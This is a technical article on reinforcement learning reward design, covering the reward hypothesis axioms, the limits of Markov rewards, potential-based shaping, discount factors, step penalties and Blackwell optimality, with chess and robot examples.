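# Reward functions in reinforcement learning: what constrains them, and how to set them for wins, draws and losses

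## What a reward can express, and which changes leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, which it gets from a rule called the reward function. The agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state (the situation it is in), to increase its expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, which is one run from start to finish, such as a single game. Later rewards usually count for less, because the sum multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it lies in the future. The agent's designer therefore has to express the goal as a reward. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, conjectured that this is always possible. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of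 what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. If the hypothesis is true, a suitable reward always exists, however hard it is to find. Knowing any exceptions would save a designer from searching for a reward that doesn't exist.

### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the conjecture to hold, but neither confirmed nor refuted the conjecture itself. They define a goal as a set of preferences over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and, because the world and the agent may both act at random, over gambles between histories. Four of their five conditions are the axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for economics.

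Completeness means that the goal ranks any two gambles, either placing one above the other or treating them as equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles, so anyone who prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss must prefer the win to the loss. Independence means that adding the same chance of a third outcome to both gambles doesn't change which is better. A player who prefers plan A to plan B must still prefer A when both plans carry the same ten per cent chance of a power cut that ends the game. Continuity means that, for any three ranked outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For a chess player, some chance of winning, with a loss otherwise, is worth exactly as much as a certain draw.

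Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if one can give every history a number, its utility, such that the gamble with the higher average utility is always preferred. The utilities are unique up to multiplying them all by a positive factor and adding a constant.

That already yields a reward of sorts, equal at each step to the amount by which that step raised the utility of the whole history. But computing it may require a perfect memory of everything since the start, whereas reinforcement learning normally relies on a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent experience. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

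It rests on a way to state how strong a preference is without using numbers. If A beats B by as much as C beats D, then in utilities u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Rearranging the terms and halving both sides gives an equivalent statement, that a fair coin toss between A and D is exactly as good as one between B and C. The axiom is that putting the same step t before both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, whatever A and B are. When γ(t) is 1, the agent does not mind which of two equally likely histories is delayed, even if it likes one of them far better.

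Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

Unrolling the equation expresses the utility of a history as a discounted sum of rewards, as Sutton wanted. The preferences determine the discount factor, which may differ from one step to the next. The reward is unique up to a positive factor.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached closely related results a year earlier, starting from preferences over trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in a world with well-defined states. They strengthen the fifth axiom in stages. Under memorylessness, the past doesn't affect how futures compare, and each step gets a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Even a goal without memory therefore need not reduce to a plain sum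 of rewards. Additivity is stricter. It lets one optimise each unknown stretch of a trajectory separately, which forces the multiplier to 1 and gives the plain sum. Path-obliviousness is the strictest condition, under which only the start and end count, so the utility of a trajectory is φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ that scores states. Their examples are chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, in contrast to gymnastics and diving, where judges score how the athlete performs.

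Bowling and colleagues connect the two accounts by proving that memorylessness is equivalent to their own fifth axiom with γ allowed to exceed 1, and that additivity is equivalent to the same axiom with γ equal to 1. Their version adds ordinary discounting and doesn't assume that anyone observes the full state. In games, goals that depend only on the result are among the easiest cases for the theory.

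### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the reward hypothesis by asking whether a Markov reward can always express the behaviour a designer wants. The designer could specify a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each type of task, they found environments in which no Markov reward expresses what the designer specified.

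One of their counterexamples is small enough to check by hand. It has two states and two actions, left and right, and the task is to go left in one state and right in the other, no matter which. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. A policy's return is then the sum of what the agent earns in state 1 and what it earns in state 2. L₁ and R₁ are the earnings from always going left or right in state 1, and L₂ and R₂ are the same for state 2.

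- The acceptable policy "left in 1, right in 2" earns L₁ + R₂. It must beat "left in both", which earns L₁ + L₂. So R₂ > L₂.
- The acceptable policy "right in 1, left in 2" earns R₁ + L₂. It must beat "right in both", which earns R₁ + R₂. So L₂ > R₂.

No choice of numbers does both. The same problem arises on a grid when the task is "always move in the same direction", where the agent may choose any of the four directions but must stick to it. In each case, whether an action is good depends on what the agent does elsewhere, which a reward computed from one step at a time can't take into account. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. They also cite a solution from later work by Abel's group, which is to enlarge the state until it includes the missing information. Chess programmers routinely do this because a player can claim a draw by threefold repetition, so the current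 board position alone is not enough to determine the result.

A weaker counterexample has the designer rank one policy above another when the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce identical histories, so Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a preference about outcomes.

Abel and colleagues tested how often a task has no suitable reward by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The exact shares mean little in practice because nobody picks tasks at random, but the method behind them is more useful. It compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it in a single action and writes the required differences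 in return as linear inequalities. It then either finds a reward that satisfies them or establishes that there is none, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The method needs a full description of the environment, which matters because Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

These limits don't apply when the goal is one particular deterministic policy that depends only on the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward of +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for every other action makes that policy optimal, though writing this reward requires already knowing the policy.

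### Is one number enough?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute a related but stronger claim than the hypothesis, made by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. They argue that most real decisions involve several objectives, and that a weighted sum of those objectives can't select some of the possible compromises. Suppose three ways of driving a taxi score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for safety and speed. If safety has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the balanced driver always scores 0.4, while one of the other two always scores at least 0.5. No choice of weights selects the balanced driver, even though many passengers would. Vamplew and colleagues add that some orderings, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties", can't be represented by a single number, and that an agent that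 sees its objectives separately can adapt at once when their importance changes.

A single-number reward can partly solve this problem, because it need not be a weighted sum. If the reward at the end of each trip is the smaller of the taxi's two scores, the balanced driver gets 0.4 and the extreme drivers get 0, so the compromise is best. The agent's state must then include a running tally of both scores.

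"Safety first" is a tougher case. Bowling and colleagues reply that such a goal breaks the continuity axiom, because no chance of an accident is small enough to trade for a faster trip. They say that constrained problems, in which the agent maximises one quantity while keeping the average of another at or above a floor, break the independence axiom. Suppose the floor on safety margin is 0, and three options have average scores for profit and safety margin of A (1, 0), B (3, −1) and C (0, 1). A is better than B because B breaks the constraint. But if a fair coin decides between each of them and C, the A mixture averages (0.5, 0.5) and the B mixture (1.5, 0). Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the B mixture is better because it makes more profit. Mixing A and B equally with C has reversed the preference between them, which independence forbids.

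Researchers disagree about why Markov rewards cannot express some risk-averse goals. In an example that Bowling and colleagues discuss, chance gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses another 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, its best plan is to choose the opposite of what chance gave it, which guarantees a total of 1. No Markov reward produces this plan, because the plan depends on the past and a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that does not. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first number to the state. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to the independence axiom instead. Each explanation fits a different kind of risk aversion. An agent that merely values its second pound less than its first has a utility for the final total, so independence holds, and an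 ordinary reward can express the goal if the state includes the running total. A penalty on variance itself is not an average over outcomes, so independence can fail.

The two camps mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a goal that breaks an axiom is defective or is a legitimate goal that rewards cannot capture. In 2024, Abel and colleagues lean towards the second view. Their main concern is completeness, which leaves no room for values that may not be comparable at all, such as happiness and justice. They want designers to know what they give up when they write down a reward. Someone training a program to win at a board game gives up very little, and Vamplew and colleagues themselves accept that a game like Go may have a single, clearly defined objective.

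### Multiplying every reward

Once a reward function expresses the goal, many others express it equally well. Multiplying every reward by a number c multiplies the return of every episode by c, and therefore the expected return of every policy. If c is positive, the ranking of policies stays the same, so giving a chess program +100 and −100 instead of +1 and −1 doesn't change the best way to play. If c is negative, the ranking reverses, and the chess program is now rewarded for getting checkmated. If c is zero, all policies tie.

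This holds for agents that maximise only return. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) state this condition in a footnote to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, because some algorithms add a separate bonus for keeping the policy random, and the size of the rewards then determines the bonus's relative weight. Adding the same constant to every step's reward can also change the best policy, since longer episodes collect more of it.

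### Hints that cancel out

A program that hears nothing until the end of an eighty-move game has little to learn from, and the natural remedy is to pay it for progress along the way. Careless payments of this kind have a bad history, which includes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a safe form. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that scores states by how promising they look. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add to its reward

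F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the extra payments over an episode of three steps, discounting each one as the return does:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If every terminal state has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) is left when the episode ends, and the agent's actions can't change it. Every policy's expected return from a given start state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the full ranking of policies stays the same.

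Chess shows the bookkeeping. Let the agent play White with γ = 1, a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and let Φ be the material balance at 0.1 per pawn, counting a knight as three pawns and a queen as nine. One step runs from White's turn to White's next turn, so it includes Black's reply. In this game White picks up a knight, later sacrifices the queen, and mates:

| Event | Balance in pawns | Φ | Shaping reward |
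|---|---|---|---|
| Opening position | 0 | 0 | none |
| White wins a knight | +3 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| White gives up the queen | −6 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| White mates | game over | 0 | +0.6 |

The shaping rewards sum to zero, so White's return is 1, the same as without shaping. If White instead wins a queen and then blunders into stalemate, it gets +0.9 for the queen, loses 0.9 on the final move, and ends with a return of 0, the value of a draw.

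If the final potentials keep their material value instead of being set to zero, the return for the win by sacrifice drops to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the return for the draw with an extra queen rises to 0.9. The agent would then prefer the draw, which is why terminal states need a potential of zero. A simpler bonus of 0.1 per pawn of captured material, with no penalty for White's own losses, fails for another reason. Black starts with 39 pawns' worth of material, so capturing all of it adds 3.9, nearly four times the reward for winning. The agent would have a strong incentive to capture all of Black's material before giving mate.

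Two papers differ on how to set the potential when an episode stops at a time limit. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, hold that it must be zero there too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, leave it at its usual value and bound the leftover term. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, that term is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential. The choice hardly matters when episodes are long and discounting shrinks the term, but it can matter a great deal when γ = 1, because the term does not shrink.

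Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which people often overstate. For any bonus that is not a difference of potentials, some environment exists in which adding it changes the best policy, so no such bonus is guaranteed to be harmless when the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves or what rewards it gives. A designer who knows the rules of a game may well find a bonus of another form that leaves the best policy unchanged in that game, though without the general guarantee.

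Lu, Schwartz and Givigi extended the result to games with several players in 2011. The reasoning is nearly the same. Each player has their own potential. When the other players' policies are held fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary one-agent problem, and the telescoping sum shifts all of that player's returns by the same amount, so a best reply remains a best reply. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which everyone is playing a best reply to everyone else, so the shaped game has the same equilibria as the original. The proof does not establish which equilibrium the players will learn when there are several.

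In chess, the shaped rewards of White and Black still add up to zero only if Black's potential is the negative of White's. Material balance has this property. A potential that credits each side for its own king's safety has it only if it also subtracts the opponent's score. Many game programs learn by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. Without this property, a self-play program that stores one value per position and flips its sign for the other player would assign wrong values.

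### Shaping as a head start

In 2003 Eric Wiewiora showed what potential-based shaping amounts to inside a learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step moves it towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Its error at each step is

r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

A second learner trains on the shaped rewards, with initial estimates Q′ that are lower than the first learner's by exactly Φ(s). Its error is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q′(s′, ·) − Q′(s, a). Substituting Q′ = Q − Φ cancels all the potentials and leaves the first learner's error. Given the same experience, the two learners therefore make identical corrections, and their estimates always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so both learners rank the actions in the same order and behave the same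 way.

A learner with shaping whose value estimates start at zero therefore behaves the same as a learner without shaping whose estimates start at Φ. The potential acts as a first guess at the value of each state, meaning the expected return from that state onwards, and experience gradually overwrites the guess. This also explains why Ng, Harada and Russell recommended the true optimal values as the potential, since the first guess is then already right. Nobody can set a large neural network's initial estimates state by state, so shaping is the practical way to supply the guess.

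### The same optimum, very different learning

If shaping only sets a starting point, a poor one should slow learning, and recent experiments found that it does, by a surprisingly large amount. Müller and Kudenko trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal values as its potential, which is the best guidance possible. When all estimates started at 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. From 0 it learned fast but took a while to settle, and from 0.01 it did both quickly. Here the optimal actions earn a shaped reward of exactly zero and all others earn less. Estimates that start too high therefore make the agent try every action before it can tell which is good, and estimates that start too low make it keep repeating whatever it tried first.

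Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential everywhere except at terminal states, which shifts all shaping rewards, except those for reaching a terminal state, by a fixed amount b. They compute b from the initial estimates and the usual reward per step. In grid experiments with five runs per setting, only the matching b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When the reward was −1 per step, however, this shift made the potentials large and negative, so ending an episode anywhere brought a large bonus, and some runs got stuck returning to the place where the time limit had once cut them off. The choice of shift also affected learning with a neural network on two standard control tasks. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, shifts at or below zero beat learning without shaping, and positive shifts reduced performance to almost nothing. In Mountain Car, with ten runs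 per shift, only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly. Their agent sees only a small window around itself and must cross a 9-by-9 grid through the single gap in a wall or in a strip of deadly lava. They trained 160 agents, ten per condition, for three million steps each, and registered their main comparisons in advance. They tested two potentials, the straight-line distance to the goal and the length of the shortest walkable path. The table below shows results for the lava task with the larger window, and its first column is roughly the average success rate over all of training.

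| Reward | Success over training | Share of early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 0.56 | 0.225 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.533 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.289 |

All three rewards have the same best policy, apart from the effect of the small leftover at the time limit. Yet the shortest-path hints helped a lot, while the straight-line hints gave no detectable benefit. The advantage of the shortest-path potential over no shaping only just passed the conventional significance threshold with this window (p = 0.0499), but was clearer with a smaller one (p = 0.007). A bonus that rewarded approaching the goal without penalizing retreat, and so did not telescope, ruined all 20 runs that used it. With this bonus, stepping back and forth between two squares forever was worth about 2.0 in discounted reward, about as much as reaching the goal.

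Agents die in lava because lava is a terminal state, and terminal states have potential zero. The other potentials are negative, rising from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal. Halfway along, a straight-line agent gets about +0.5 for stepping into lava and about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The hints still add up to the same total over a whole episode either way, so dying never becomes the best policy. But an agent early in training does not yet know what the rest of the episode holds, so it takes the immediate bonus. In simulation this only delays learning, though it is a concern when training a real robot.

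One failure is still unexplained. In the wall task with the smaller window, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential went round in loops and never learned, while every agent without shaping learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the small positive reward that a negative potential gives at every step, even to an agent standing still. They shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized, but 2 of 10 agents still failed. These comparisons were exploratory and used one algorithm with one group of settings, which also rescaled rewards during training, so they point to a risk but don't reliably measure how often it occurs.

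Much current work lets the potential change while the agent learns, which the original proof does not cover. Adamczyk and colleagues use the agent's own running estimate of a state's value, multiplied by a strength η. They prove that learning converges for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The upper limit is about 0.005 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. On 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting, the best overall strength was about 2, roughly 400 times that limit. The method sped up learning across the suite, but their game-by-game comparison overstates the benefit because it picks the best strength for each game after the fact. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys twelve families of such methods and lists as unresolved how fast the shaping rewards can change before learning becomes unstable.

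## Discounting, time limits and penalties per move

Designers often add a discount factor below 1 or a fixed penalty per move for convenience, without meaning to change the goal. But either one can change which policy is best, unlike potential-based hints, whose effects cancel over an episode.

### Why endless tasks need a discount

An agent that earns 1 per step forever collects an infinite total, and so does an agent that earns 2, so the totals can't rank them. A discount factor below 1 makes the sums finite. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, no return can be larger than

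r_max + γ·r_max + γ²·r_max + … = r_max/(1 − γ).

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every value lies between −100 and 100.

Discounting also guarantees that a simple procedure finds the values. The Bellman update sets each state's estimated value to the highest total that any action offers, where the total is the action's reward plus γ times the average estimated value of the states that may follow. Applying the update to two different sets of estimates adds the same rewards to both, so the results can differ only through the part multiplied by γ. The largest gap between the two sets therefore shrinks to at most γ times its old size, a property that makes the update a contraction. Repeating it brings every starting guess to the same values, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives as one reason why the field uses discounting. Halving the error takes at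 most 69 rounds at γ = 0.99 and at most 693 at γ = 0.999.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, states both results for endless tasks with bounded rewards and γ below 1. At γ = 1 they can fail even in a tiny problem. If a state leads only back to itself and gives no reward, its value satisfies V = γV. The only solution is 0 when γ is below 1, but every number is a solution when γ = 1.

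A game that always ends doesn't need discounting to keep returns bounded or to make the computed values converge. Chess is declared a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so every game ends, and its return is a single final reward between −1 and 1. Computing the values backwards from the final positions makes all of them exact after as many rounds as the longest game has moves. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) accepts γ = 1 for tasks of limited length, but notes that people commonly use a lower value to favour early rewards.

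### What a discount does to choices

Discounting can make a program give up a certain win. Suppose a chess program receives 1 for a win and 0 for a draw, and can choose between a slow plan that certainly wins after 200 moves and a sharp plan that wins after 20 moves with a probability of 30 per cent and otherwise draws. At γ = 0.99, the slow plan is worth 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134 and the sharp plan is worth 0.3 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.245, so the program maximises its expected discounted reward by choosing the sharp plan. The slow plan is worth more only when γ¹⁸⁰ exceeds 0.3, which requires a γ above about 0.9933.

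*Why wait?* (2026) describes a common interpretation of the discount factor as the probability, at each step, that the interaction continues. Setting γ = 0.99 then weights a win as if every move carried a 1 per cent chance that the game would end with no reward for either player. Such a game would last 100 moves on average, and this number, 1/(1 − γ), is the effective horizon. Rewards beyond it still count, but a reward 100 steps away has only 37 per cent of its full weight. Self-play games don't end at random like this, so the discount accounts for a risk that isn't there.

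A short horizon can have an abrupt effect. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared two planners on tasks where it helps to gather observations before committing to an answer. One planner's objective counted information gain as well as reward, and the other's counted only reward. On two tasks that called for several observations, the planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on one task and 22 points higher on the other, about the same lead as without discounting.

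Raising γ doesn't always push choices in one direction either. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a fork where the left branch is best for very low and very high γ, and the right branch is best in between. The same happens if the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and another of 4 after four steps, while the right branch gives 3 after one step. The right branch is then better only for γ between about 0.35 and 0.75. So even if two values of γ produce the same behaviour, values between them may still produce different behaviour.

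### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds the same number b to every reward, perhaps to make them all positive. Over an episode of T steps the return changes by

b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

If episodes never end, adding a constant b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. It also doesn't change if all episodes have the same length. In most games, though, the policy influences the episode length T, and a positive b rewards the agent for prolonging the game. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the agent receives an extra 0.18 in a game of 20 moves and an extra 0.87 in a game of 200 moves, nearly as much as for an immediate win.

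Pardo and colleagues saw this in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose reward includes a bonus for every step it stays up. An agent trained with γ = 1 and no information about the time left learned to stay in place, which still earned it the bonus.

If γ is below 1, a designer can keep the constant b from favouring shorter or longer episodes by adding b/(1 − γ) on the last step instead of b, as if b were added forever. The constant then adds b/(1 − γ) to the discounted return, whatever the length of the episode. Müller and Kudenko's constant shift of the potential has the same effect.

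### A penalty for every move

A step penalty is a negative constant that a designer adds on purpose, so that the agent doesn't dawdle. Take a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, with no discounting, and charge 0.05 per move. A loss in 5 moves returns −1 − 0.25 = −1.25. A draw in 40 moves returns −2.0. The program does better by losing at once than by holding the draw. For a penalty c the draw is better only if

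−40c > −1 − 5c, that is, c < 1/35 ≈ 0.029.

The penalty per move must be smaller than the difference in reward between the two results divided by the difference in the number of moves. If no game lasts more than 200 moves, a penalty of 0.005 never makes a guaranteed loss score higher than a guaranteed draw, or a guaranteed draw higher than a guaranteed win.

However, programs rarely choose between results that are certain. At 0.005 per move, a plan that takes 100 more moves adds 0.5 to the total penalty. If the alternative to winning is a draw, the program will give up as much as 50 percentage points of winning chance to save those moves. To limit this to one percentage point, the designer needs a penalty of 0.0001 per move. The chess program Leela Chess Zero keeps speed out of the result and estimates the number of moves left separately.

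### Traps

The choice between speed and safety matters more for robots, because some of their mistakes are permanent. In *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2000) and *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2002), Koenig and Liu studied robots near steep slopes and staircases, where reaching the goal matters more than speed. They compared a goal reward, given on arrival, with an action penalty, subtracted for each action. They showed that without discounting, the plan with the highest expected reward under action penalties is certain to reach the goal if any plan can guarantee reaching it. With discounting, neither reward function ensures this.

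The numbers from the chess example also apply to the robot. Suppose the safe route takes 200 steps, and a shortcut past the stairs takes 20 steps but has a 70 per cent chance of leaving the robot stuck at the bottom forever. If each action carries a penalty of 1 and there is no discounting, a stuck robot accumulates penalties forever, so the expected total penalty is infinite for the shortcut and 200 for the safe route. At γ = 0.99, the total penalty for being stuck forever is only 100. The expected penalty is then 0.3 × 18.2 + 0.7 × 100 = 75.5 for the shortcut and 86.6 for the safe route, so the robot takes the shortcut.

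A discounted goal reward of 1 leads to the same mistake, with the wrong choice valued at 0.245 and the right one at 0.134. The two rewards always favor the same choice because the discounted penalties for arriving after T steps add up to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and minimizing that sum is the same as maximizing γᵀ.

Koenig and Liu explain the mistake by showing that discounting makes the agent risk-seeking, with a convex exponential utility function. At γ = 0.99, arriving after 80 steps instead of 100 raises the value of the goal by 0.081, while arriving after 120 lowers it by only 0.067. The agent therefore prefers an even chance of taking 80 or 120 steps to a certain 100. Koenig and Liu also offer a remedy, the Selective State-Deletion Method, which works alongside standard planners.

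Their guarantee for undiscounted penalties doesn't carry over to board games, because it relies on the trapped robot being penalized forever. In a board game, the penalties stop when the game is lost, which is why a quick loss could look attractive above. The guarantee also doesn't help when no plan is sure to succeed, because every plan then has an infinite expected penalty. In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado discuss a rule for such cases that ranks plans by their probability of reaching the goal, then breaks ties by expected total penalty. This is another "safety first" ordering, which no single reward expresses in general.

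### How close to 1 is close enough?

In a given problem with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor close enough to 1 can still produce that ordering. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ below 1 that is sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy always exists in a finite problem. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so two policies have equal values at only finitely many values of γ, unless they are equal at all of them. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains, the range of discount factors therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, proved that there is always a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which any policy optimal for the discounted problem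 is also Blackwell optimal. For the choice between the two chess plans, the threshold is 0.9933.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this means when an agent receives 1 for success at the end of an episode and 0 otherwise. If a policy succeeds with probability p and takes L steps on average when it does, its discounted return is approximately

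p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

As γ approaches 1, the second factor also approaches 1, so the ranking depends on p, and L matters only between policies with equal p. Blackwell-optimal policies therefore have the highest possible chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest average path to success.

Ayoub and colleagues call a small step penalty equivalent to this kind of discounting. The two are not exactly equivalent when failure also ends the episode. Discounting leaves a reward of 0 for failure at 0 however long the attempt took, but a step penalty lowers the return with each step of a failed attempt, so it favours failing fast.

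However, the threshold can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player zero-sum games (one player's gain is the other's loss) in which one player moves at a time and both see everything. It cites earlier constructions with random moves in which the effective horizon at the threshold grows like 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states, so 30 more states make it about a thousand times longer. In the known examples without randomness, the horizon grows more slowly, but still faster than any fixed power of n. The paper tightens the bounds on the threshold by comparing only policies that differ in a single state.

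Computing time also rises with the horizon. Allamigeon and colleagues put it at roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds for a standard method that knows the rules, and at the cube of that for some methods that must learn them from experience. These are worst cases, and an ordinary game may be far less demanding. Nobody can work out the threshold for chess, but setting γ = 1 in a game that ends removes the need to find it.

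For tasks that continue indefinitely, Boutilier and Puterman (1995) argued for dropping the discount and maximising the average reward per step. Adding a constant to every reward then doesn't change which policy is best, since it shifts every policy's average equally. But the average ignores anything temporary, so an agent may waste its first million steps without penalty. It also suits games poorly, because a player wants the best average per game, not per move. If a new game starts as soon as the last one ends, the sharp plan earns 0.3/20 = 0.015 per move and the certain win earns 1/200 = 0.005, so the program again chooses the sharp plan.

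### Choosing γ in practice

The objective of a game that ends doesn't require a discount. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts economists, who treat the discount factor γ as a fact about people's preferences, with reinforcement learning researchers, who often treat it as a setting to tune. They usually lower it because neural networks learn more reliably that way, even when the true objective has no discount, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A long horizon requires estimates of rewards far ahead, and noisy or sparse data make those estimates poor. *AdaGamma* (2026), which lets the discount vary from state to state, reviews research showing that a lower γ works like regularization, the standard practice of limiting how much a model fits noise.

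In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent adjusts the settings of a genetic algorithm while it runs, larger discount factors (γ) helped with planning far ahead but made learning less stable. In *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025), an agent builds formulas for predicting share returns, one symbol at a time. Across values of γ from 0.5 to 1, both algorithms tested did best at 1. Any lower value favoured short formulas, because finishing sooner meant the reward was discounted less.

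*XQCfD* (2026) uses a rule of thumb that sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the episode's length and keeps γ between 0.95 and 0.995. For a game of 200 moves, the rule gives γ = 0.975. At the start of the game, a win on the last move would be worth 0.006 of its full value, so the rule is a bad choice for a game whose only reward comes at the end.

Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by experiment when they trained language models to solve mathematics problems. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and discounted it for every token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning. They recommend the lowest γ that does not reduce accuracy in training, which a simple bisection search can find. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the average response of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91 per cent. With two larger models and four harder tests, responses shrank by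 14 to 43 per cent. Accuracy dropped slightly on one of those tests and rose on the others.

A smaller γ shortened the responses further but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts. Discounting the whole response, including the answer, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers. If the policy changed too fast, it could collapse into stopping early, so the training also penalized large changes.

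A designer can also change γ during training, as OpenAI did with its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five. For a game with one reward at the end, the evidence favours starting from γ = 1 and lowering it only if learning is unstable.

### The discount that the code leaves out

Most policy-gradient programs don't quite maximise the discounted return they are supposed to. The exact formula for improving that return uses γ to discount the rewards that follow each action, and also multiplies the whole update for step t by γᵗ, because what happens at step t counts for less when valued from the start. Practical code usually leaves out this second factor, which at γ = 0.99 would reduce the update for move 200 to 13 per cent of its size.

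Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether the shortened formula improves some other objective instead. They proved that in general it doesn't correspond to any. In their example the agent can continue or stop in state 1, and if it continues, it can collect a reward of 1 in state 2 or decline it. Each state has its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, and σ(θ) is the probability of the better action there. Without γᵗ, the update directions are

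- for θ₁: γ·σ′(θ₁)·σ(θ₂)
- for θ₂: σ(θ₁)·σ′(θ₂)

If both were slopes of one function, the first would change with θ₂ at the same rate as the second changes with θ₁. The rates are γ·σ′(θ₁)·σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)·σ′(θ₂), which are equal only if γ = 1. The shortened formula leaves out how changing the policy affects which states the agent visits, as *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) also points out.

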